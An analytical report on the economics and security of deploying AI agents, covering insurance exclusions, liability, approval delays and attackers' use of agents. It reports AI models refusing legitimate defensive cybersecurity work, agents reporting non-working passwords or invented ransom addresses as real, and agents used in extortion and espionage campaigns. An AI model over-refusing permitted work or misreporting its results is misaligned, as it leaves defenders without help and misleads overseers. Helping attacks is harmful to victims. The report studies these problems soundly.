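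If all 1,000 firms use the same model and have accidents only when it fails for everyone, the average cost is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. To pay that, it needs a reserve of $990 million instead of $10 million. If keeping money in reserve costs 5 per cent a year, each client's premium rises from $10,500 to $59,500, although no client's own risk has changed.

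PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) calls this accumulation risk. It gives insurers a reason to limit how much they will pay under each policy, or to refuse cover for failures of a shared model. That reason is weaker when an accident comes from the client's own choices, such as giving an agent access to every account, because clients need not all make those mistakes at the same time. An insurer could in principle cover such accidents and exclude only failures of a shared model.

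Insurers have priced other dangers that had little history. Since the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States has had a federal program that shares the cost of terrorism losses with insurers. Once a year, it requires them to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes adapting this exercise for AI. An insurer could use it to find out how many of its clients depend on the same model, but not how likely that model is to fail.

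### What insurers have removed, and what they sell

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so by default they covered losses it caused. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026, three optional exclusions for generative AI came into use in the United States. They came from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes the standard wording many insurers build on. The descriptions below are based on Verisk's account in the trade publication *Carrier Management*.

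| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes, if generative AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built around a language model almost certainly fits this definition. The exclusions apply to any harm "arising out of" such a system, a phrase that could cover a loose connection. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim if that estimate contributed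 to it.

These exclusions probably matter less for agents than for chatbots and building plans. General liability policies pay mainly for injury and physical damage, and ISO had already removed many digital losses from them in the 2000s and 2010s. In the earlier example of an agent that broke into a university's database, the recruitment firm would probably have claimed on its cyber or professional liability policy.

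The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions, professional mistakes and the management of other people's money. It removes coverage for claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen points out that the insurer could invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved. A firm that never used an agent could then have to pay its own lawyers to prove that it hadn't.

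Counts of these exclusions don't show how many insurers use them. Rosanes reports that the insurance seller Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there had been none. But one insurer that files the same form in 40 states could account for 40 records, and an insurer with permission to use an exclusion need not put it in any policy. AIG, for example, obtained permission but has no current plans to use it, according to Allen. Testudo's co-founder predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately, but he sells coverage to replace what they remove. A lawyer quoted by Carrier Management noted that insurers could lose customers if they adopt broad exclusions.

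Cyber insurers have moved more cautiously. In August 2026, Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* reported that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording. Most were clarifying how their policies applied to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE said its policies still cover losses if AI leads to an ordinary cyber incident.

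Cases without an intruder are difficult. A company might give an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might instead exploit one and expose customer data. Cyber policies usually require a security event such as unauthorised access, but the company authorised the agent's access. If an agent makes a costly decision while working as designed, some insurers may not treat the result as a cyber loss. Insurers are also discussing exclusions for model failures that affect many firms at once. According to Allen, Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

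A firm may therefore have several policies and still not know which would pay. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer AXA XL named four kinds of AI loss that involve different policies, including a fraudulent payment and an outage at an AI provider, but did not say which policy covers which loss. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, while coverage for many more is uncertain under older policies.

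A Geneva Association table, which Allen reproduces, sets 14 AI risks against eight types of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the problem, because a firm needs only one policy to pay for each loss. A policy for employment disputes, for example, doesn't need to cover a data breach.

Some insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re and Armilla insure against models that perform badly, and Testudo's policy covers injury, damage and financial loss that a client's AI causes to others. Testudo won't insure companies that develop AI or sell it as a service. CFC added AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Allen puts the limit of such specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per client. That would be plenty for a small firm whose agent pays the wrong supplier, but far too little for a large AI company. OpenAI reportedly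 has up to $300 million of cover, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

Deployers can't recover much from the developer either. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for some intellectual property claims. A firm that spends $6,000 a year on the model could recover at most $6,000 from OpenAI after a $1 million accident.

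### Whether lost cover slows anyone down

Allen predicts that many companies will treat an activity they can't insure almost as if the law prohibited it. That is plausible for a hospital or a bank, whose managers would have to explain an uninsured loss. For other firms, the effect depends on what they own and whether they know their policy excludes the activity.

Suppose an insurer excludes agents from the policy of a firm that could pay for a $1 million accident. If the firm notices, it may wait for a safer agent or supervise its current one more closely, because it would now bear the whole loss. A firm that could pay only $100,000 may instead drop its precautions, because it no longer has to satisfy an insurer. An exclusion that firms notice therefore slows the firms with more to lose.

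A firm that doesn't notice the exclusion still expects the insurer to pay for accidents, so it has little motive to prevent them. But no insurer is checking its precautions or charging it for the risk. If its agent causes an accident, the victims can collect only what the firm owns. The exclusion then protects the insurer without making anybody more careful, at least until the insurer rejects a claim.

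This may be common. Kenneally told Hinton that many companies had lost protection "unbeknownst to them", often without notice. Recamara (2026), in *US businesses move toward proactive risk but coverage gaps persist*, also reports that most business owners don't know about the new exclusions. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, warns that cover may be shrinking quietly. None of these sources measures how many firms are unaware, and Kenneally's company benefits from concern about the problem. But firms could miss an exclusion among the many changes to policy wording. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 changes that insurers filed between January and late April, 38 per cent of them exclusions of some kind.

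In the survey Recamara describes, 94 per cent of 1,000 business owners feared that their policies might not cover a particular event or loss. The question wasn't limited to AI, though, and owners who worry about gaps in their cover may still not know where the gaps are.

Demand for AI cover is also strong. More than 90 per cent of the firms in the Geneva Association's survey said they needed it, and over two thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums for it. This shows that firms value cover, but not that they are delaying deployment until they have it. Ten per cent is also a small increase. For a firm that now pays $20,000 a year, it would add $2,000, a fifth of the expected harm from even the carefully run agent in the example.

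AI adoption has continued to grow. In a survey by the broker Gallagher, 63 per cent of businesses were using AI in at least part of their operations, up from 45 per cent in 2024 (Carrier Management, 2026). That survey probably came too early to show any effect of exclusions that began in January 2026. Rosanes cites a better-timed survey, in which 38 per cent of building contractors reported a measurable impact from AI in 2026, up from 17 per cent in 2025. Exclusions were spreading through contractors' policies over the same period. But the contractors mostly used AI for estimates and bids, and their use might have grown even faster with full cover.

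The exclusions may not have affected many agents yet. According to Allen, a July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, estimated that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that didn't mention them. If so, many firms still had some cover for agents by default, and had little reason to delay deploying them over a lack of cover. The company sells explicit cover for agents, so it has an interest in drawing attention to policies that don't mention them.

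Policies renew at different times of year, so researchers could compare firms that received an exclusion in January with similar firms whose old policy ran until December. Without such a comparison, the claim that exclusions slow adoption is a reasonable prediction. The evidence that firms overlook exclusions is also thin, but it suggests that any slowdown would come mainly from large firms with brokers and lawyers to read the wording.

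### Compulsory cover and minimum assets

A government can make deployers take the risk of accidents into account by requiring them to carry insurance or hold enough assets to pay for an accident, much as Texas required bonds from oil drillers. Shavell compared the two approaches in 2005 and found that a minimum asset rule keeps out people with little to lose, including some whose activity does more good than harm, but doesn't change how the rest behave.

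In the running example, the $20,000 of precautions pay for themselves once a firm has $500,000 to lose. Requiring firms to hold at least $500,000 in assets would therefore be enough to make every permitted firm take them, even though an accident costs $1 million. Shavell similarly found that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm. But the rule would exclude a firm with $100,000 whose agent earned $60,000 a year. Even without precautions, that agent would cause only $50,000 of expected harm, so banning it would make society worse off.

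Under the insurance rule Shavell studied, a deployer's assets and cover together must reach a required amount. If insurers can observe care, this works better than a minimum asset rule. Suppose the required amount is $1 million. The firm with $100,000 now has to buy about $909,000 of cover, and its premium falls from about $47,000 to $9,000 if it takes the precautions. Its average yearly cost, counting the precautions, the premium and the assets it still stands to lose, is then $30,000. That is the same as a rich firm's, so the poor firm no longer has a head start. If the agent earns $35,000, both firms deploy it with care. If the precautions alone cost $30,000, neither deploys it.

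If insurers can't observe care, the result is less certain. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with assets of 50 can spend 2.49 on care to cut his chance of causing a harm of 100 from 15 to 10 per cent. He can lose at most 50, so care saves him 2.50 on average and he takes it. If the law makes him pay a premium of 3.66, he has only 46.34 left to lose and care saves him 2.32, so he stops taking care.

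Shavell chose those figures to make the decision very close. In the running example, the same effect would change the behaviour of almost only those firms with assets between $500,000 and $505,000. Ordinary moral hazard is a greater danger. If the law required every deployer to insure the full $1 million regardless of its assets, an insurer that couldn't check precautions would charge $50,000. Firms that would have run the agent carefully and profitably would then have to give it up.

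Insurers know little about how clients use agents, so compulsory cover would work better if deployers had to let insurers inspect their logs. Shavell adds that compulsory cover is usually undesirable when the victims are a firm's own customers, who can consider the risk when deciding what to buy. The case for it is therefore strongest where an agent can harm strangers.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some of the harms. Trout prefers a narrow requirement that leading AI developers insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through one specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The requirement would also bar "pure captives", insurance companies that a developer owns and uses only for itself. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has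 called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on nuclear power.

Allen objects that the United States has about a hundred nuclear reactors, in known places and under one regulator, while tens of thousands of organisations deploy AI. This is a stronger argument against requiring nuclear-style insurance from every deployer than against requiring it from a few developers. But requiring developers to carry insurance, like holding them liable, would affect careless users only indirectly.

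Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. If every insurer excluded agents, the requirement would amount to a ban. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957 and took on part of the risk itself. Allen proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses. Public money would keep insurance available, but it could create moral hazard, because firms and insurers that expect the government to pay have less reason to prevent a disaster.

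Neither compulsory insurance nor a minimum asset rule would stop criminals. An extortionist can start an agent without showing proof of insurance, and people who ignore laws against theft will ignore a rule about assets. Besides criminal penalties, Shavell suggests direct safety regulation and extending liability to someone who deals with the person causing the harm. For agents, the liable party could be the company that supplies the model, if the criminal uses a company's service.

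These rules could help attackers relative to defenders. A hospital that had to insure a security agent would pay a premium and might spend weeks answering an underwriter's questions, while its attackers would do neither. Legislators could reduce this problem by exempting agents that work only on their deployer's own systems, where the deployer bears most of the damage from a mistake. The exemption would have to be narrower for a hospital, because its patients also suffer when its computers stop working.

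## Reputation, internal approval and access to models

A firm with full insurance and no fear of lawsuits may still hesitate to let an agent act on its customers' accounts. Customers might leave after an accident, the firm's managers might not approve the agent, or the company that supplies the model might prohibit this use. Criminals and careless users face some of these obstacles too, but usually fewer.

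### A good name as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why firms keep promises that no court enforces. They answered that customers pay extra to buy from a firm they trust and stop buying if it breaks its promises. Cheating brings a one-time gain but costs the firm that extra profit in every later year. The future profit works like a bond, a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats.

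Suppose a firm's good reputation earns it an extra $100,000 a year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that income is worth about $1 million today. In the running example, $20,000 of precautions cut an agent's yearly chance of an accident from 5 to 1 per cent. If an accident would destroy the firm's reputation, the precautions save it $40,000 a year on average, so it takes them even if nobody can sue. A firm that sees each customer only once has no such income to lose and skips them. A firm whose customers forgive quickly also skips them, because if an accident costs it a tenth of its reputation's value, the precautions save it only $4,000 a year.

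Studies of data breaches suggest that investors, at least, forgive quickly. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found that a firm's shares fell by about 0.6 per cent more than expected on the day a breach became public. The loss grew the next day, then shrank until it was indistinguishable from chance. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found a larger loss of 2.1 per cent within two days. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) found that attacks hurt firms only when the attackers took customers' financial information. After those attacks, sales grew more slowly at large firms and retailers.

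Share prices also reflect expected fines, lawsuits and repairs, so the damage to reputation alone may be smaller still. But these studies cover publicly traded firms, and a small company with three clients could lose all of them.

A small penalty for breaches gives defenders less reason to protect data, and so less reason to deploy a security agent. It also makes the harm from an agent's mistakes larger by comparison. An agent that shuts down its own firm's services may hurt the firm's reputation more than a breach would, because the firm can't blame a criminal. CrowdStrike's shares lost about a third of their value in the weeks after its faulty update in 2024, although they recovered within a year. CrowdStrike is only one example, and it is a security company, but if other firms' customers react similarly, managers have reason to fear an agent's mistakes more than the intrusions it would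 stop.

### Criminals with names to protect

A ransomware victim pays only if it expects to get its files back, so a gang that takes the money and leaves the files locked will earn less from the next victim. In December 2022 a partner of LockBit, a gang that rented out its ransomware, attacked the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. LockBit apologised, gave the hospital a free tool to unlock its files and said it had expelled the partner.

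An agent that damaged files beyond repair would hurt such a gang's business. If the gang expects to earn $5 million from future victims and would lose a fifth of that, it has $1 million at stake, as much as the firm in the example above, and so has a reason to test the agent.

Reputation gives extortion gangs a reason to keep only the promises that victims can check. After police took over LockBit's servers in February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency found data there from victims who had paid, although LockBit had promised to delete it. A gang can also abandon its name when a single payment is large enough. In March 2024 the gang ALPHV reportedly kept a $22 million ransom instead of sharing it with the partner who had carried out the attack, then closed down. A thief who empties bank accounts or sells stolen passwords doesn't need the victim's trust. Reputation therefore restrains well-known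 extortion gangs more than it restrains other criminals.

### One agent's path through a large firm

Suppose a large bank wants an agent that investigates security alerts and disconnects infected machines. The table shows the approvals the bank might need and how long each might take. The times are invented.

| Step | What the bank has to settle | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Security review | What the agent can reach, and whether a malicious email could give it instructions | 6 |
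| Legal | Who pays for its mistakes, what the insurer requires, which personal data it may read | 4 |
| Procurement | Price, rival bids, the supplier's finances | 8 |
| Change control | Tests, an installation date, a way to undo the installation | 4 |
| Audit | Whether the logs show who approved each action | 4 |

One after another, these steps take 26 weeks. If the first three run at the same time, the total falls to 16.

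The difference between 26 weeks and 16 can decide whether the review is worthwhile. Suppose the agent would prevent $10,000 of losses a week, and the review takes $40,000 of staff time. The agent has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fault that would cause a $5 million outage, and the review catches half of such faults, so it prevents $250,000 of expected harm. At 26 weeks the review costs $300,000, including the losses the bank suffers while it waits, which is more than the harm it prevents. The cost falls to $200,000 at 16 weeks, which makes the review worthwhile.

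The people who approve the agent may also be more cautious than the bank's interests justify. If an agent halts payments, the manager who approved it will have to explain the decision, but that manager is unlikely to be asked about an intrusion that an agent still under review would have stopped. The adoption condition treats the deployer as a single actor, but in a large firm the person who decides may take much of the blame for a mistake and receive little of the gain.

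Lohn gives no figures for how long purchasing rules delay security tools. Changes to working systems can be slow. Hospitals take more than a year on average to install a security fix, though neglect may explain as much of that delay as approval does. Attackers skip purchasing rules and approval. Lohn points out that an intruder can load a tool even onto a classified network without the process that the network's defenders must follow.

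Lohn suggests that an organisation could approve a product line once and accept each new release automatically. This would save months, but a new model may behave differently from the one the organisation tested. AI could also answer technical questions for purchasing officials who would otherwise have to wait for an expert. Lohn expects that organisations may delegate decisions to AI because they fear rivals who do so, perhaps more than because the technology improves.

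A large bureaucracy can use AI heavily once it has decided to. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a month for cyber defence. That figure doesn't show how long approval took or how much the models are allowed to do on their own.

An organization's size also partly explains slow approval. The owner of a five-person company can install an agent in an afternoon, and so can a five-person gang. Comparing a small gang with a large bank therefore overstates the effect of who bears the consequences of harm.

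### Models that refuse defenders

Developers train models to refuse requests that could help an attacker, and they add filters to block such requests. Defenders often need the same help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse defenders' requests. It examined how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 responded to 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect working computer systems from professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests, if answers too vague to be useful are counted as refusals.

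| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Claude refused 19.5 per cent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 6.6 per cent. The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the others. These rates imply that about one request in twenty contained such a word, so the words can't explain most of the refusals.

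The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests from users who said they had permission, and 11.6 per cent of other requests, possibly because attackers often claim permission too. When the researchers removed these claims from the refused requests and reran them, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. This is weak evidence that the claims caused the refusals, because rerunning only the refused requests can't raise the rate, and a model may answer an unchanged request on a second try.

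The true refusal rates are probably lower than the study's figures. A program counted refusals by searching for set phrases, including "could be used for" and "potentially malicious", which a helpful explanation of malware might well contain. In a check of 200 responses, the program classed 50 per cent as refusals and human reviewers classed 35 per cent. Some requests also weren't clearly defensive, such as one for a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network.

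All three models date from 2024, but defenders still complain about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports that even verified specialists may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Software developer techtipsy's post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how Claude found a flaw in the developer's own product, but a safeguard stopped it from making the one-line fix. Applying for an exemption would have required an identity document and a wait of several business days.

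Campbell and colleagues warn that refusals could do more damage when an agent works alone. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent might skip the step and report the job as finished. If refusals were independent and as common as in the study, an agent that had to analyse malware, respond to the incident and harden the system would complete all three steps only 30 per cent of the time. A deployer could reduce this problem by having the agent try a second model or alert a person.

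The study also argues that attackers avoid this friction, because they can pick a model that doesn't refuse or retrain one until it complies. The study included no attackers, so it didn't test this. The argument is plausible, but defenders can download an unrestricted model too.

Hugging Face did much the same in July 2026, while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent the attackers' commands to commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords from leaving its systems.

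Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty* that the switch delayed the response, and that most organisations lack the expertise to change models during an attack. Hugging Face gives no figure for the delay. Bianco works for the security research arm of Cisco, which sells security products. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had itself reduced its models' refusals for a test, so the attacker had not gone looking for an unrestricted model.

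For many defenders, the obstacle to using an open model is probably their own employer's approval process. Hugging Face advises organisations to have a model they can run themselves vetted before an incident. If a bank needs 26 weeks to approve a model, starting after an intruder gets in is too late.

### Early access for chosen defenders

Developers have also given selected defenders models that the public can't get. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 initial partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with a weaker model. In June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6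 Sol first to 20 government-approved partners, according to The Next Web.

Early access put these partners ahead of attackers, a reversal of the usual order, at least in the search for flaws. The length of that lead depends on when attackers can get a similar model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If so, partners admitted in April had a lead of 8 to 14 months, and the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June had 6 to 12 months. If the lead was only 6 months, a 26-week approval process at one of the newer partners might have used up all of it.

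Getting access to models also takes time. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Once admitted, they still have internal work to do. Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that a supplier's decision to admit a company doesn't make the company ready. Governments can also restrict access. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the United States put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in June, partly because of a claim that users could bypass their safeguards.

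Finding flaws sooner helps only if someone fixes them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and 75 had been patched. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, but some maintainers also asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies using another Anthropic tool, with a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these companies patching their own code, whereas open-source patches usually depend on volunteers. Defenders who control their code can therefore gain more from a publicly available model than defenders who rely on others for patches gain from early access to a better one.

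Access programmes can also reduce refusals, but how much depends on the tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as getting past a login system, Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its usual filters and 2.0 per cent through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent.

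These requests are much riskier than most of those in the student competition, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The test is also weak evidence about Blue, which OpenAI intends for more routine work such as malware analysis. But it shows why developers are reluctant to offer the Red models to everyone. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts browser cookies, which would be just as useful to a thief.

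Most defenders remain outside these programmes. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September, at most 1 per cent of the number Anthropic expects. Hugging Face, a prominent technology company, joined OpenAI's programme only after the break-in.

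The count understates how many organisations benefit, because security companies can use the models for clients that have no access themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists companies that do this, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, but acknowledges that too many defenders still lack access. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support, with priority for defenders such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced that it would expand its verification programme to include Mythos, with safeguards. Small organisations may therefore catch up with large ones, but probably after the first partners' lead has shrunk.

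The programmes also do more to give defenders early access to models than to give their agents autonomy. OpenAI urges Daybreak customers who use its coding agent to switch from full access to a mode that automatically checks risky actions before they run, and it recommends human oversight for higher-risk work. In Anthropic's work on open-source software, people had checked about two thirds of the serious flaws before the company reported them. A defender can therefore get a powerful model first and still run it with less autonomy than an attacker who gets a similar one later.

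Refusals and early access matter much less when comparing careless and careful firms. An agent that pays invoices rarely makes a request that looks like an attack, so both kinds of firm can usually get the same model on the same day. The careful firm may still start using it months later because it has an approval process and a reputation to protect.

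## How criminals and state hackers have adopted automation

Attackers automated their work long before language models could do it. Researchers or hobbyists built many of the early tools. Profit-seeking criminals adopted them in large numbers later, usually after someone had packaged them for people with little skill.

### Worms, botnets and kits

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Two early worms caused damage through carelessness rather than greed. In 1982 researchers at Xerox described worms they had built to share work among idle machines, one of which malfunctioned overnight and crashed many of the laboratory's computers. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that kept reinfecting the same machines and overloaded thousands of them, though he apparently didn't intend any damage.

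The Slammer, Blaster and Sasser worms had no way of making money, but each appeared sooner than the last after Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited. Slammer struck in January 2003, six months after the fix. Blaster arrived that summer, 26 days after the fix for its flaw, and Sasser took 17 days the following spring.

Automated attacks became profitable with botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one person's control. In February 2000, a 15-year-old Canadian used hijacked machines to knock Yahoo and eBay offline, seemingly for prestige. American prosecutors did not bring their first case against someone who had made a business of botnets until 2005, when they charged a Californian named Jeanson Ancheta.

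Kits let criminals use automation they couldn't have built themselves. Thieves were tricking AOL customers out of their passwords in the mid-1990s, and by 2004 anyone could download a free phishing kit containing a copy of a bank's login page and the code to collect what victims typed. Exploit kits, which try a series of known flaws on everyone who visits a web page, were on sale by 2006. Criminals kept using free phishing kits even though many of them secretly sent a copy of the stolen passwords to whoever had written the kit.

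State hackers have varied in how carefully they automate attacks. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, checked that it had reached the right equipment before causing damage. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. WannaCry, a ransomware worm that American and British officials blame on North Korea, infected more than 200,000 computers in May 2017 but had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid. It brought in well under $200,000, and a researcher stopped most of its spread by registering a web address that the worm looked up. A government that expects little further punishment can release automated tools that a government with more to lose would test for months.

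### The campaigns disclosed in 2025

In 2024 researchers at the University of Illinois reported that an agent built on GPT-4 could exploit most of a small set of known software flaws when given their descriptions. Evidence that attackers were using agents on real victims followed in 2025, and Adkins and colleagues list several cases from that summer. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model to generate its commands while it ran. In August, Anthropic disclosed that an extortionist had used Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal, decide how much money to demand and write the threats. Anthropic counted at least 17 victims. Another criminal had used Claude to write ransomware to sell to others, as the kit makers had done with their kits.

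In the best-documented case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few. The agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as using stolen passwords to go further into a network. The percentage doesn't measure how much control the agent had, because an operator who makes only five decisions in a campaign of 1,000 steps may still determine the result.

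The agent also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret it had uncovered. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group still used the agent for espionage, where early detection can ruin months of preparation.

Anthropic worked from its own logs, so it observed the agent's autonomy directly instead of inferring it from traces in victims' systems. But outsiders couldn't check the percentage, and the logs may have been incomplete. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that state hackers can divide an operation among several AI providers, each of which sees only requests that look like reasonable security work. That makes it hard for any one company to calculate how much of a campaign an agent carried out.

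Attackers weren't clearly ahead of lawful users at this point. In June 2025, two months before Anthropic disclosed the extortion case, an agent from the company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite people to report flaws in their software. The agent had submitted more than 1,000 reports in a few months.

Attackers had not widely adopted agents either. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* classified AI's effect on each stage of an attack as none, shown only in research, some real use or large-scale use. Most AI-driven attacks on software had appeared only in research, but those on people, such as phishing and faked voices, were already happening on a large scale. The paper cites a 260 per cent rise in voice phishing in 2023, though that figure covers all such attacks, whether or not they used AI.

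According to the same paper, studies from 2023 to mid-2024 found AI-written phishing messages less effective than messages written by people. If AI contributed to the early growth in phishing, attackers adopted it while its messages were still less effective, because it let them send many more.

### From experiments to a free tool

By July 2026 attackers were letting agents run much more of an attack. The security company Sysdig uncovered one example, a ransomware attack called JadePuffer. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that the agent rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. But the agent may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it locked the victim's data in a way that made recovery impossible even if the victim paid.

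In August, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research arm, was investigating an intrusion in which an attacker had used agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses in under ten hours. Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, reports the company's estimate that this would once have taken at least ten days. If those were eight-hour working days, the agents made the attacker about eight times as fast. Although Unit 42 sells protection against such attacks, one of its executives said that attackers were using AI at every stage, "piece by piece by piece", but that fully agentic attacks were still to come.

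The tool most closely linked to the rise in the autumn was ARTEX, a free program that a Chinese security engineer had published for authorised penetration testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents works towards it using whatever language model the user has connected. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates the release to July and the first known malicious use to August at the latest. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates the release to August. On either date, attackers were using the tool within about two months, whereas more than a year had passed between the Illinois experiment and the first disclosed campaigns.

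The engineer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, saying that criminals had abused it, but copies and a paid version remained. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone on the internet could see. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports a longer count of 8,427 panels between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Withdrawing the original evidently didn't stop the tool from spreading. It is less clear how many of its users were attackers, because security researchers and testers use it too, and the October publicity probably attracted more of them.

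ARTEX is also cheap to run. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected it to DeepSeek's Flash models, which cost little and had no visible safeguards against attacks presented as penetration tests. According to Greig, Amazon found that groups with links to China used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services, then used the stolen accounts to pay for the search for more credentials. These groups left other people to pay for running the agent and to bear the harm from its mistakes.

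### Counting the attacks of autumn 2026

Three official bodies reported on the rise that followed. On 24 November, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, as Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes. On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of campaigns around the world since at least October. ("Super Intelligence" is the FBI's term for AI.)

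| Body | Where its information came from | Number of attacks | Evidence of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's commission | Reports that companies must file | 830 in 16 days | None in the figures |
| NCSC | Organisations in several sectors | Not given | Inferred from the tools attackers used |
| FBI | Reports from victims and its own investigations | Not given | Inferred mostly from speed and behaviour |

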